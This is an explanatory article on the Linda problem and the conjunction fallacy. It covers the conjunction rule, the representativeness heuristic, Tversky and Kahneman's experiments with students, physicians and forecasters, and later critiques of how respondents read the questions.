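# The Linda problem and the conjunction fallacy

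## What is the Linda problem, and why is the common answer wrong?

The Linda problem is a puzzle about probability that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised to study how people judge uncertain events. A respondent reads a short sketch of a fictitious woman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The respondent then says which of two statements is more probable:

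- Linda is a bank teller.
- She is a bank teller and also takes an active part in the feminist movement.

Most people choose the second statement, but it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. A conjunction is two statements joined by "and". People commit the fallacy when they compare a conjunction directly with one of its parts and judge the conjunction more probable.

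The less famous Bill problem has the same structure as the Linda problem. Bill is described as 34, intelligent but unimaginative, compulsive and generally lifeless, and at school he was strong in mathematics but weak in social studies and the humanities. Most respondents think he is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby. In both problems, the basic event, B, fits the description badly (bank teller, jazz player), and the added event, A, fits it well (feminist, accountant). The mistake is to rate "A and B" as more likely than B.

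### The conjunction rule

The law that the common answer breaks follows in two steps from the definition of conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The standard definition, as in the University of Hawaii's *Conditional Probability*, is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), for any B whose probability is above zero.

Multiply both sides by P(B), and the result is

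P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B).

P(A and B) equals P(B) multiplied by P(A given B), which is a probability and so is at most 1. P(A and B) therefore can never exceed P(B). This limit, called the conjunction rule, also holds when P(B) is zero, because P(A and B) is then zero too. By the same reasoning, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A).

The derivation does not require A and B to be independent, that is, to leave each other's probability unchanged. People often state the rule in a form that does require it. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, calculate P(A and B) by multiplying P(A) by P(B), which is correct only for independent events. Their example uses independent events: half the cards in a pack are red, one in thirteen is a queen, and one in twenty-six is a red queen. For "red" and "heart", which are not independent, multiplying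 gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, but the true chance of drawing a red heart is 1/4, since all hearts are red. The conjunction rule still holds, because 1/4 is no greater than the probability of drawing a red card (1/2) or a heart (1/4).

The hearts also show that a conjunction can be as probable as one of its parts, but never more probable. "Feminist bank teller" would be as probable as "bank teller" if Linda could not be a teller without being a feminist. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, apply the general formula to Linda and conclude that the sketch is irrelevant to the correct answer. However strongly her student politics suggest feminism, they cannot raise P(A given B) above 1.

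The same rule follows without multiplication. The extension of a statement is the set of possible cases in which it is true. Adding a condition can remove cases from this set but cannot introduce new ones. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule therefore holds in several rival formal theories of belief as well as in the ordinary probability calculus, so a respondent cannot justify the common answer by adopting one of those theories.

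The conjunction rule was also useful to psychologists because a respondent who breaks it has made an error, whatever the truth about Linda. Nobody knows how probable it is that she works in a bank. People with different knowledge may reasonably give different figures, so an experimenter has no basis for marking 2% or 10% wrong. Probability theory mostly constrains how a person's judgments fit together, and the conjunction rule is about the simplest such constraint.

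### Why the wrong answer is attractive

To explain the common answer, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how probable an outcome is by how representative it is, meaning how well it matches their mental picture of the person, group or process it comes from. They called this rule of thumb the representativeness heuristic. A comment can be representative of a politician, for example, and a sequence of heads and tails can be representative of a fair coin.

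The representativeness heuristic is a fairly sensible habit. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, gave three reasons why people would rely on it: representativeness is easy to assess, probable events are usually more representative than improbable ones, and people overestimate how closely the two are related. Kahneman (2018), in the text of his Nobel lecture, treats the heuristic as one instance of attribute substitution, a wider process in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier, related one without noticing.

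The substitution does damage where the two qualities part company, and detail is one such place. A longer description is never more probable than a shorter one that it includes, but it can easily be a better likeness. The theory behind this is Tversky's own earlier work on similarity. In Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, each object is a collection of features, and the similarity of one object to another is a weighted balance:

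similarity = θ × (features they share) − α × (features only the first has) − β × (features only the second has).

The weights θ, α and β are zero or more, and each set of features counts according to how prominent it is. Similarity increases when the objects gain a shared feature or when either loses a feature the other lacks. In block capitals, E is more like F than like I because E and F have more strokes in common.

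In Linda's case, the first object is Linda as the reader imagines her, and the second is the typical bank teller. Readers imagine Linda as a feminist, although the sketch never mentions feminism, but they don't imagine the typical teller as one. Changing "bank teller" to "feminist bank teller" therefore moves feminism from the set of features only Linda has to the set both share. The first term grows, the amount subtracted in the second shrinks, and the third stays the same. Adding feminism thus improves the match, even though it can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's simplest example of the effect is that a blue square is more similar to a blue circle than to a circle.

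This may be especially likely with written descriptions of people. Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, had students at the Hebrew University read brief descriptions of two people and rate their similarity from 1 to 20. Giving both people the same extra trait, such as being a socialist, raised the rating by 6.5 points on average. Giving the trait to only one of them lowered it by about 0.3. With drawings of landscapes and houses, differences affected the ratings more than shared features did. The students compared two individuals, not an individual with a group, so the results apply only loosely to Linda, but they suggest that in a written description, a matching detail raises perceived similarity a lot and a mismatch lowers it only a little.

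Two small demonstrations in the 1983 paper show that people's judgments of representativeness can differ from their judgments of frequency. In one, 68% of 105 Stanford undergraduates said it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. Yet 78% of a different group of 102 said that more female students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. A weight between 124 and 125 pounds is typical because it is near the middle of the range, but very few students fall within a single pound.

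The other demonstration concerned Hollywood actresses. Of 105 respondents, 65% thought being divorced more than four times was more representative of an actress than voting Democratic. In a separate group of 102, however, 83% thought that more actresses voted Democratic than had been divorced that often. The reason is different here. Repeated divorce is part of the stereotype because people believe it is much more common among actresses than among other women, and a trait can distinguish a group in this way even if most of its members lack it.

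In neither pair does one outcome include the other, so nobody in these two studies broke the conjunction rule. The studies do show that when a question is plainly about numbers, people do not simply base their answer on the stereotype. They therefore distinguish probability from resemblance. In the Linda problem, the two conflict, and participants are asked for a probability.

### A worked example

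Some invented numbers show how a description can point strongly towards "feminist bank teller" and leave "bank teller" the more probable answer all the same. Take 100 women who work as bank tellers, 10 of them feminists. Suppose that Linda's description fits 30% of the feminists and 2% of the other 90. It then fits 3 feminist tellers and 1.8 of the rest, which makes 4.8 tellers in all. (Anyone troubled by the fractions can start with 1,000 tellers.)

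The probability that the description fits a woman is 0.30 if she is a feminist teller and 0.048 if she is a teller and nothing else is known about her. The description is therefore about six times as likely for a feminist teller, and in that sense "feminist teller" matches the evidence better.

But the problem gives the description and asks the reverse question, what Linda does. Of the women who fit it, 4.8 are tellers, including 3 feminist tellers. Dividing each count by the number of all women who fit the description gives the probabilities. If there are 600 of them, the probability that Linda is a teller is 0.8%, and the probability that she is a feminist teller is 0.5%. A different total would change both probabilities but not which is larger. A description more typical of feminists would not make "feminist teller" more probable than "teller" either. Even if it fit all 10 feminist tellers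 and none of the other 90 tellers, both counts would be 10, and the probabilities would again be equal.

Tversky and Kahneman recognized that someone could be quite justified in ranking the conjunction first if they reported the probability of the description given the job instead of the probability of the job given the description, but they did not think this explained their results in general. A second comparison can also cause confusion. Of the 4.8 tellers who fit the description, 3 are feminists, or 62.5%, so a reader who thinks "if she is a teller, she is probably a feminist one" is right. But that reader is comparing the 3 feminist tellers with the 1.8 who are not feminists, while the first statement in the problem covers both groups.

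### The ranking experiments

Tversky and Kahneman began the experiments in Jerusalem in 1974, several years before the Linda problem, by giving 184 people four personality sketches. Each sketch matched the stereotype of an occupation and clashed with that of a political party, or the other way round. After each sketch came a list of five or six possible descriptions of the person. Half the respondents saw the matching and clashing descriptions as separate items, and the other half saw them combined into one, as in "a cab driver who is a member of the Labor party". The other four items were the same for everyone. Half the respondents ranked the list by how representative the person was of each group, and half by how probable it was that the person belonged to it.

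For all four sketches, respondents on average ranked the combination as more representative and more probable than the badly fitting item alone. According to Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 report, the average correlation between the two sets of mean ranks was .96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

No one in Jerusalem saw both the combination and the badly fitting item on the same list. This is an indirect test, in which different people judge the two statements and the experimenter compares the groups. Tversky and Kahneman called a violation of this kind a conjunction error and kept "conjunction fallacy" for a direct test, in which each person judges both. Respondents in an indirect test have not contradicted themselves, because none of them compared "B" with "A and B", while those who commit the fallacy in a direct test could have noticed their mistake.

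Respondents took both kinds of test, one with the Linda sketch and the other with the Bill sketch. Each sketch came with eight statements. Linda's list had the bank teller, the active feminist and the combination of the two, along with five fillers: a teacher in an elementary school, a bookstore worker who takes yoga classes, a psychiatric social worker, a member of the League of Women Voters and an insurance salesperson. In the direct test, respondents ranked all eight statements for one sketch from most to least probable. They then took the indirect test, ranking a shorter list for the other sketch. This list had the same kind of fillers and either the combination or its separate parts.

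Three groups took part. The naive group were undergraduates at Stanford and the University of British Columbia with no background in probability or statistics. The informed group were graduate students in psychology and education, and medical students, all of whom had taken at least one statistics course. The sophisticated group were doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory. The table uses the 1983 figures. The mean ranks show where each statement stood relative to the five fillers, and a lower number means that participants judged the statement more probable.

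| Group and sketch | Broke the rule, direct test | Mean ranks, direct: "A and B" / B | Mean ranks, indirect: "A and B" / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, Bill | 92% | 2.5 / 4.5 | 2.3 / 4.5 |
| Naive, Linda | 89% | 3.3 / 4.4 | 3.3 / 4.4 |
| Informed, Bill | 86% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 4.2 |
| Informed, Linda | 90% | 3.0 / 4.3 | 2.9 / 3.9 |
| Sophisticated, Bill | 83% | 2.6 / 4.7 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Sophisticated, Linda | 85% | 3.2 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 4.3 |

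The conjunction ranks above the basic event in all twelve comparisons. Tversky and Kahneman had expected this in the indirect tests but not in the direct ones, where they thought even untrained respondents would notice that "bank teller" appeared twice, once alone and once with an addition, and would rank the two correctly. Having both statements on the list made no consistent difference to the ranks, and training made hardly any difference. The sophisticated groups were small, with 32 people for each sketch in the direct test, so the few points that separate them from the undergraduates are weak evidence of a difference. But sampling noise does not explain a rate above 80% among doctoral students in decision science.

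To find out whether resemblance followed the same pattern, Tversky and Kahneman had a separate group of 88 undergraduates rank the same eight statements by how closely Bill or Linda resembled the typical member of each class. For Linda, 85% gave the predicted order of feminist, feminist bank teller, then bank teller, and 87% gave the corresponding order for Bill. These are sensible rankings of resemblance, but they nearly match the rankings of probability. Across the eight statements, the correlation between mean ranks for resemblance and for probability was .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda. (Kahneman later gave .99 for Linda.) Kahneman could hardly imagine stronger evidence that people substitute a judgment of resemblance for one of probability, though a correlation between two sets of averages cannot by itself show that resemblance produced the probability rankings.

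The indirect result has held up in recent work. Wong, Cheng and Feldman ran a preregistered replication in which 1,032 participants each saw only one of four versions, and the Linda findings again supported the effect. Indirect tests may be the better guide to judgment outside the laboratory, as Tversky and Kahneman argued, because a physician or a judge usually considers one event without a more inclusive one to compare it with. But only direct tests can show that people will violate the rule with both statements in front of them, and the list of eight is a fairly weak direct test because the fillers can hide the fact that one statement includes another. Tversky and Kahneman next removed the fillers and showed 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% still chose the feminist bank teller.

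## Do physicians and forecasters make the same error?

The students who judged Linda had no professional knowledge to draw on, and nothing depended on their answers, so experts ranking outcomes in their own field might be harder to mislead. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with physicians, who often have to predict by intuition.

### Physicians and symptoms

They recruited 103 internists: 37 from the Boston area who were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard, and 66 with admitting privileges at the New England Medical Center. The problems were five short cases. In one, a 55-year-old woman had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) ten days after an operation to remove her gallbladder. The physicians ranked six possibilities by how probable it was that they would be among the conditions she experienced:

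- dyspnea and hemiparesis (shortness of breath and partial paralysis)
- syncope and tachycardia (fainting and a fast heartbeat)
- hemiparesis
- calf pain
- pleuritic chest pain (pain on breathing)
- hemoptysis (coughing up blood)

Dyspnea is typical of an embolism and hemiparesis is very atypical, so hemiparesis is the basic event, like "bank teller", and dyspnea is the added event, like "feminist".

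Each physician took two or three of the cases as indirect tests and then the rest as direct tests. In the direct tests, an average of 91% of physicians ranked the pair above the unlikely symptom, with a range of 73% to 100% across cases. The mean ranks were 2.7 for the pair and 4.6 for the unlikely symptom, close to the 2.8 and 4.3 in the indirect tests.

On average, physicians ranked the pair almost two places above hemiparesis alone, so they must often have ranked some other symptom between the two. A more or less arbitrary choice between near-equals would not explain that gap, even if nearly all patients with an embolism are short of breath and the pair is therefore almost as probable as hemiparesis alone.

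A separate group of 32 Stanford physicians ranked the same lists by how representative each item was of the patient's condition. In all five cases, their judgments correlated above .95 with the probability judgments. Medical knowledge seems to have given the physicians a more accurate picture of the typical patient without stopping them from using that picture to judge probability.

The physicians might also have taken "hemiparesis" to mean hemiparesis alone, in which case their ranking would be defensible. To prevent this, the instructions included a reminder that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. Of the 62 physicians who were asked at the end whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others, 60 chose "among". They answered from memory, after doing the rankings, but the result is so lopsided that the "hemiparesis alone" reading is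 unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman then gave the same questionnaire to another 24 physicians, mostly residents at Stanford Hospital, and confronted them with their errors. A few mentioned the nature of clinical experience, but they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. People who had merely misunderstood the question would be more likely to say so.

Not all groups of physicians make the error this often. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues (2014) gave 153 residents in Athens hospitals a description of an obese 42-year-old office worker with chest pain and a family history of coronary artery disease. Of these residents, 68.6% failed to rank Huntington's disease, a rare inherited disorder that nothing in the description suggests, above the combination of Huntington's and coronary artery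 disease. Earlier training in biostatistics made no detectable difference.

When Msaouel and colleagues tried the questionnaire on seven other residents, four broke the rule. Even after a long discussion, they were very reluctant to accept the mathematical reading and insisted that it was far more reasonable to attend to the man's many risk factors for heart disease. The researchers suggest that clinicians often weight the probability of a diagnosis by the harm of missing it, which would favor any item that mentions heart disease. They concede that some residents may have read the statements differently, and they counted missing answers as wrong. Their 68.6% is therefore less reliable than the 91% from 1983.

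### Outcomes that take two steps

Some physicians go further and rate the conjunction above both of its parts. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) reports that Crupi and colleagues found this double error in two surveys in 2018, among 62% of physicians in one and 49% in the other. In the embolism case, it would mean judging dyspnea with hemiparesis more probable than dyspnea alone. Resemblance does not obviously explain this, since dyspnea, the typical symptom, should match an embolism better alone than with hemiparesis, just as "feminist" matched Linda better than "feminist bank teller" did.

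Arkes and colleagues studied outcomes that require two events in a row. They asked 67 obstetricians how likely a vaginal delivery was for a baby coming brow first during labor. The baby had to turn to a deliverable position, and the delivery from that position had to succeed. They asked 84 lung specialists how likely it was that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which required that a nodule be cancerous and that the biopsy detect it. Each physician estimated the overall probability first and then the two components. By the researchers' count, 74.6% of the obstetricians and 86.9% of the lung specialists made an error.

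These percentages are not comparable with those from 1983, because Arkes and colleagues also counted an error when the overall estimate equaled one component and the other was below 100%. Such an answer is incoherent in a two-step problem, but it does not rate the conjunction as more likely than the component it equals. The size of the overestimates is more informative. On average, the obstetricians' overall estimates exceeded the product of their own two component estimates by 12.8 percentage points, and the lung specialists' did so by 19.8.

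Putting the component questions first barely helped. In a third survey, 70.3% of 64 obstetricians still erred, and only one of the 215 physicians in the three surveys gave an overall estimate equal to the product of the component estimates. Arkes and colleagues conclude that physicians did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognize when to use it. They don't think representativeness applies, because neither step is unusual in the way that hemiparesis is.

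An obstetrician who makes this mistake may overestimate the chance of a safe vaginal delivery and delay a cesarean that the true probability would justify. Arkes and colleagues began their research because a child had died from injuries sustained during a prolonged labor, after counseling based on the same kind of misjudgment.

### Causes and motives

Tversky and Kahneman had already described a second way people make the error. In the Linda problem, the added event, being a feminist, seems likely because it fits the description of Linda. When they removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less likely than either "feminist" or "bank teller". In the second kind of problem, the added event need not fit a description of anyone. It seems likely because it is a plausible cause of the event it is added to, a motive for it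 or something that commonly goes with it.

Their simplest example concerns a Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. They asked 115 undergraduates which was more probable, that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Although the two statements appeared together and there was no sketch to distract anyone, 58% chose the second.

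The researchers then changed the second statement to say that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that Mr. G., an unrelated man from the same survey, was over 55. Both men were chosen at random, so each part of the statement was as probable as before, but the two parts were no longer connected. The error rate fell to 29% among 90 respondents, which suggests that the connection between age and heart attacks accounted for about half the errors.

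A connection of this kind can also produce the double error. In another problem, Peter, a college runner whose best mile that season took 4:06, was about to race again. Of 96 Stanford undergraduates, 76% ranked "second half-mile under 1:55 and the mile under 4 minutes" above at least one of its two parts, and 48% made the double error of ranking it above both. Averaging the two parts' probabilities could not produce that ranking, because an average lies between them. Yet no student ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06, so they respected inclusion when comparing two times.

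Adding a motive has much the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about John P., a meek, married owner of an import-export company who had a conviction for smuggling and was again under police investigation. The students ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. Half the students saw a list that included the statement that Mr. P. had killed an employee. In the other half's list, he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The second statement excludes killings from revenge or in self-defense, so it cannot be more probable, but its mean rank was 2.90, against 3.17 for the killing with no stated motive (a lower number again means more probable). Half the students who read the version with the motive ranked it above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, while only 23% of the others ranked the killing above that possibility.

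According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not immediately come to mind when one hears of the act. The last condition suggests that the longer forecast gives readers an idea they might not otherwise have had.

### Forecasts made in 1982

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. That July, they asked different questions of 115 participants in the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each event, one group judged the outcome alone, and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

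| Outcome alone | With the added cause | Who answered | Mean estimate, alone | Mean estimate, with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California that causes such a flood | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| A complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension | Congress participants | .14% | .47% |
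| A 30% drop in US oil consumption | A dramatic increase in oil prices and such a drop | Congress participants | .22% | .36% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The flood figures came from students, so only the questions on Poland and oil provide evidence about professional forecasters.

The means are geometric, which keeps a few high answers from dominating when answers range from a hundredth of a percent to 50%. Respondents chose from nine categories, including .1%, .5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Adding the invasion more than tripled the mean estimate, but on a logarithmic scale that is only about three-quarters of the step from .1% to .5%. The effects for the flood and oil questions were each about a third of a step between adjacent categories.

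### Did the detail act as a reminder?

No one in these groups rated both versions of a forecast, so the results are conjunction errors, not conjunction fallacies. A more charitable explanation is that the longer version reminded people of a way the outcome could happen, which those who saw the shorter version had overlooked.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a well-informed analyst would put the chance of an invasion of Poland at 1% and the chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion at 40%. The probability of both is then .4%. If breaks without an invasion add .1%, the total probability of a break is .5%. An analyst who is asked only about a break and does not think of Poland will answer .1%, while one who reads about the invasion will answer .4%. These answers are close to the actual means of .14% and .47%, but neither analyst has judged a conjunction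 more probable than its part. The first analyst's estimate is too low because it leaves out the possibility of an invasion, while the second's estimate of the longer statement is sound.

Tversky and Kahneman's account is fairly close to this. They describe the California earthquake as a "reminder" of how a devastating flood could happen, and they speculate that the oil effect was smaller than the Poland effect because a large drop in consumption already brings higher prices to mind. But they also propose that the longer version inflates the estimate, because people more naturally ask how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both are together, and the high answer to the first question raises their answer to the second. In the invented example, the 40% would raise the estimate for the conjunction above .4%.

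The published means cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If the oil question alone brought prices to mind, a pure reminder effect should have disappeared there, but the observed effect only shrank. This slightly favors the inflation explanation, though some participants may not have thought of prices until they read about them. The murder result is open to the same doubt because no student saw both versions of the killing.

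The Mr. F. and Peter problems are better evidence that a causal link can mislead people even when a reminder cannot explain the error. Respondents saw both statements, so they could use anything they learned from the longer one when judging the shorter one. But they were mostly or entirely undergraduates. The physicians committed the fallacy in direct tests, which the forecasters never took.

Even so, if the two groups of forecasters were alike, their estimates cannot both have been right on average. Either those who judged the break alone put its probability too low, or those who judged it together with the invasion put the probability too high. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities in their conclusions. An estimate that leaves out the most likely way a crisis could start is also a serious error for someone who relies on it, though the remedy would be to think of more ways a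 crisis could start rather than to distrust detail.

It is also hard to guard against such errors on one's own. Tversky and Kahneman point out that even a sophisticated judge can hardly make sure that an event has no more specific version that would seem more probable. To be certain, the judge would have to break every event down into elementary possibilities and add up their probabilities, which is impossible in many practical situations.

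### The warning about scenarios

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for things like stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging probability. One reason is the conjunction error. When a lawyer guesses at a motive or an analyst supplies a plausible cause, the story becomes more coherent and therefore more convincing, although each added detail can only make it less probable.

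The other reason is that a scenario follows a single path. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which make an easy story to tell. A careful plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. People therefore tend to judge success more likely than an equally probable failure. If a plan has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan will fail slightly more often than it succeeds, though no particular failure looks likely.

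In *Conjunction Fallacy*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) applied this warning to futurists. After retelling the Poland experiment, he asked readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to predictions. He also noted that the indirect design had an advantage, because participants who saw only the shorter statement could not be led by the longer one to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

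Yudkowsky is right that a prediction with many parts is less probable than any one of them, and a reader who believes the whole story has probably been misled. But the Poland experiment supports his warning less than he suggests, because the detail may have improved the forecasters' judgment of what could happen. A futurist's details may likewise show readers how an outcome they had dismissed could happen. This can be a good reason to think the outcome more likely than before, but not to expect it to happen in exactly that way.

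Knowing about the error may not be enough to correct it. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay observed that forecasters who see only the detailed version cannot easily tell what estimate they would have given for the simpler one. Even if they knew that the two estimates conflicted, they would not know from that alone which one to change.

### How common is the error?

Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, but they acknowledged that they had designed the problems to elicit conjunction errors and that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. For example, consulting physicians chose an unrepresentative symptom for each medical case, and the researchers paired it with a highly representative one. The average error rate of 91% applies to cases with that structure and does not show that physicians misjudge nine out of ten combinations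 of symptoms on the ward.

Later work has not filled the gap. In her review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Katya Tentori concludes that the fallacy affects experts as much as laypeople, but notes that only a limited number of comparisons produce it. When a problem does produce it, the added event is typically both very probable and well supported by the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar limit. Their respondents did not commit the fallacy when given "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", although being bored by music fits Bill's description well.

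In *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, Veloz and Sobetska (2024) reviewed 4,080 articles published up to 2016 that cited the 1983 paper, to see how much of the possible range researchers had covered. Of these, 272 contained experiments on probability estimates, and only 37 reported all three probabilities needed: those of A, of B, and of A and B together. Many of the others gave only the percentage of people who committed the fallacy, which does not show how large their errors were.

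The 37 articles yielded 416 sets of three estimates, spread unevenly. Only three sets had both parts at about 50% or more and the conjunction at 50% or less, although this situation is ordinary. Two independent events with a 60% chance each, for example, have a 36% chance of both happening. Almost none of the sets concerned events with a probability below 10%, where all the 1982 forecasts lie. Veloz and Sobetska also found no systematic attempt to measure how often people commit the fallacy in real situations.

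## Do people misunderstand the question?

The error rates reported so far are accurate only if respondents understood the question as the researchers meant it. If they understood it differently, ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" might be sensible. Critics have proposed other readings of "bank teller", "probable" and "and".

### The other readings

A respondent who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, just as a customer who sees "coffee" and "coffee with milk" on a café menu expects the plain coffee to come black. On that reading, the common answer can be correct, as in the worked example above, where 3 of the tellers who fit Linda's description were feminists and 1.8 were not.

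"Probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible" or "believable", that do not obey the laws of probability. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant to explain why respondents might choose one of these meanings. The sketch of Linda is mathematically irrelevant, as explained earlier, so respondents who assume it is there for a reason will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

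The two psychologists gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the word "probability" as if to someone with limited German, to see which meanings people choose. Fifteen of the students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation of the word. But the most common paraphrase was "possibility", which does not justify their answer, because if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is also possible that she is a bank teller. The objection holds only if people give the word a meaning under which an extra detail can make a description rate higher, such as "makes a credible story".

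"And" sometimes adds two groups together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) gives the example "We invited friends and colleagues to the party", which does not mean that every guest was both. "Bank tellers and feminists" could likewise mean everyone who is either, which is a larger group than the bank tellers. This reading is much less natural for the original statement, that Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

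Tversky and Kahneman ran into a problem of this kind in an early study, in which most respondents thought a description more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. They decided that this might not be an error, because people may use "teacher" to exclude physical education teachers, much as they often use "animal" to exclude insects. They proposed calling an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake and not just a verbal one.

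### Rewording the Linda problem

Their 1983 paper describes a series of what they called "increasingly desperate" attempts to make respondents obey the rule.

| Version of the Linda problem | Respondents | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Choose the more convincing of two arguments | 58 undergraduates | 65% |
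| Rate, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Showing respondents only two statements does not rule out any of the three readings. It may even encourage them to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", because otherwise the question seems too trivial to ask.

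The rating scale was meant to avoid encouraging respondents to reinterpret the statements, since it makes sense to rate two statements even when one includes the other. Respondents still gave the conjunction an average rating of 5.6, compared with 3.5 for "bank teller".

In another test, participants chose the more convincing of two arguments. One was that "bank teller" was likelier because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some women tellers are not feminists, and Linda could be one of them. The other was that "feminist bank teller" was likelier because Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The first argument should have corrected anyone who thought that "bank teller" excluded feminists, yet 65% found the second more convincing.

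Adding "whether or not" is a direct way to rule out the same reading. With this wording, 57% of respondents rated the conjunction higher, 27% gave both statements the same rating, and only 16% rated the conjunction lower. However, when separate groups each rated one statement, the plain "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the version with "whether or not" 3.9 and the conjunction 4.5. The first two mean the same thing, so mentioning feminism seems to have raised the rating. Tversky and Kahneman thought respondents might have taken the phrase as a hint that Linda had feminist leanings.

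None of these changes settles what "probable" means, but the bet avoids the problem by leaving the word out. A bet on "feminist bank teller" can win only if a bet on "bank teller" would also win, even if the first makes a better story. However, the bet was hypothetical, and someone who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists could still reasonably prefer the conjunction. The "whether or not" version rules out that reading but leaves the meaning of "probable" open.

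The graduate students' result is harder to interpret. Their courses may have taught them to apply the conjunction rule, or merely to understand "probability" in its technical sense. Interviews supported the first explanation, since untrained respondents had generally noticed that one statement included the other but had not seen why it mattered. Still, one of these respondents accepted the rule and then remarked, "I thought you only asked for my opinion," which is close to what the critics suspect.

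### Tennis and dice

In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg won Wimbledon for the fifth time, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that Borg would reach the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes. Seventy-two percent ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set".

To check how people read the statements, the researchers showed 56 Stanford students possible results of the match, set by set, and had them mark which statements each result agreed with. With very few exceptions, the students took the statements literally. They counted a match in which Borg lost the first set as agreeing with "Borg will lose the first set" whether he went on to win or lose, and they accepted the conjunction only when both parts were true. This is good evidence against unusual readings of "but" and of the shorter statement, though these students had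 not made the forecasts. When the researchers asked physicians how they had read the symptoms, nearly all said they had taken them in the inclusive sense.

The dice problem uses neither "and" nor "probable". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. Players choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

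The second sequence is the first with a G added in front, so the first appears whenever the second does. From any given starting roll, the second is only two-thirds as likely, but its larger share of greens makes it look more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence, as did 62% of those who played hypothetically.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeat Macdonald's objection that players may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, not their order. On that reading, the second choice is the best. The chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls. Tversky and Kahneman also tested RGRRRG against RGRRR, and 63% of 59 respondents preferred the longer sequence. This does not answer Macdonald's objection, because the longer sequence again contains two greens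 and four reds. However, the instructions specified a sequence on successive rolls, so the players would have had to ignore a fairly plain statement of what they were betting on.

### Counting men with heart attacks

Another set of questions used percentages instead of probabilities. Respondents estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The words "percentage" and "both" leave little room for the critics' readings, but 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for the second question.

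The students who broke the conjunction rule might instead have estimated how common heart attacks are among men over 55. When the researchers asked 55 other students for that estimate, the average answer was 59%, compared with 45% from those who had broken the rule. This shows that not all of the rule-breakers were answering that question, though some may have been.

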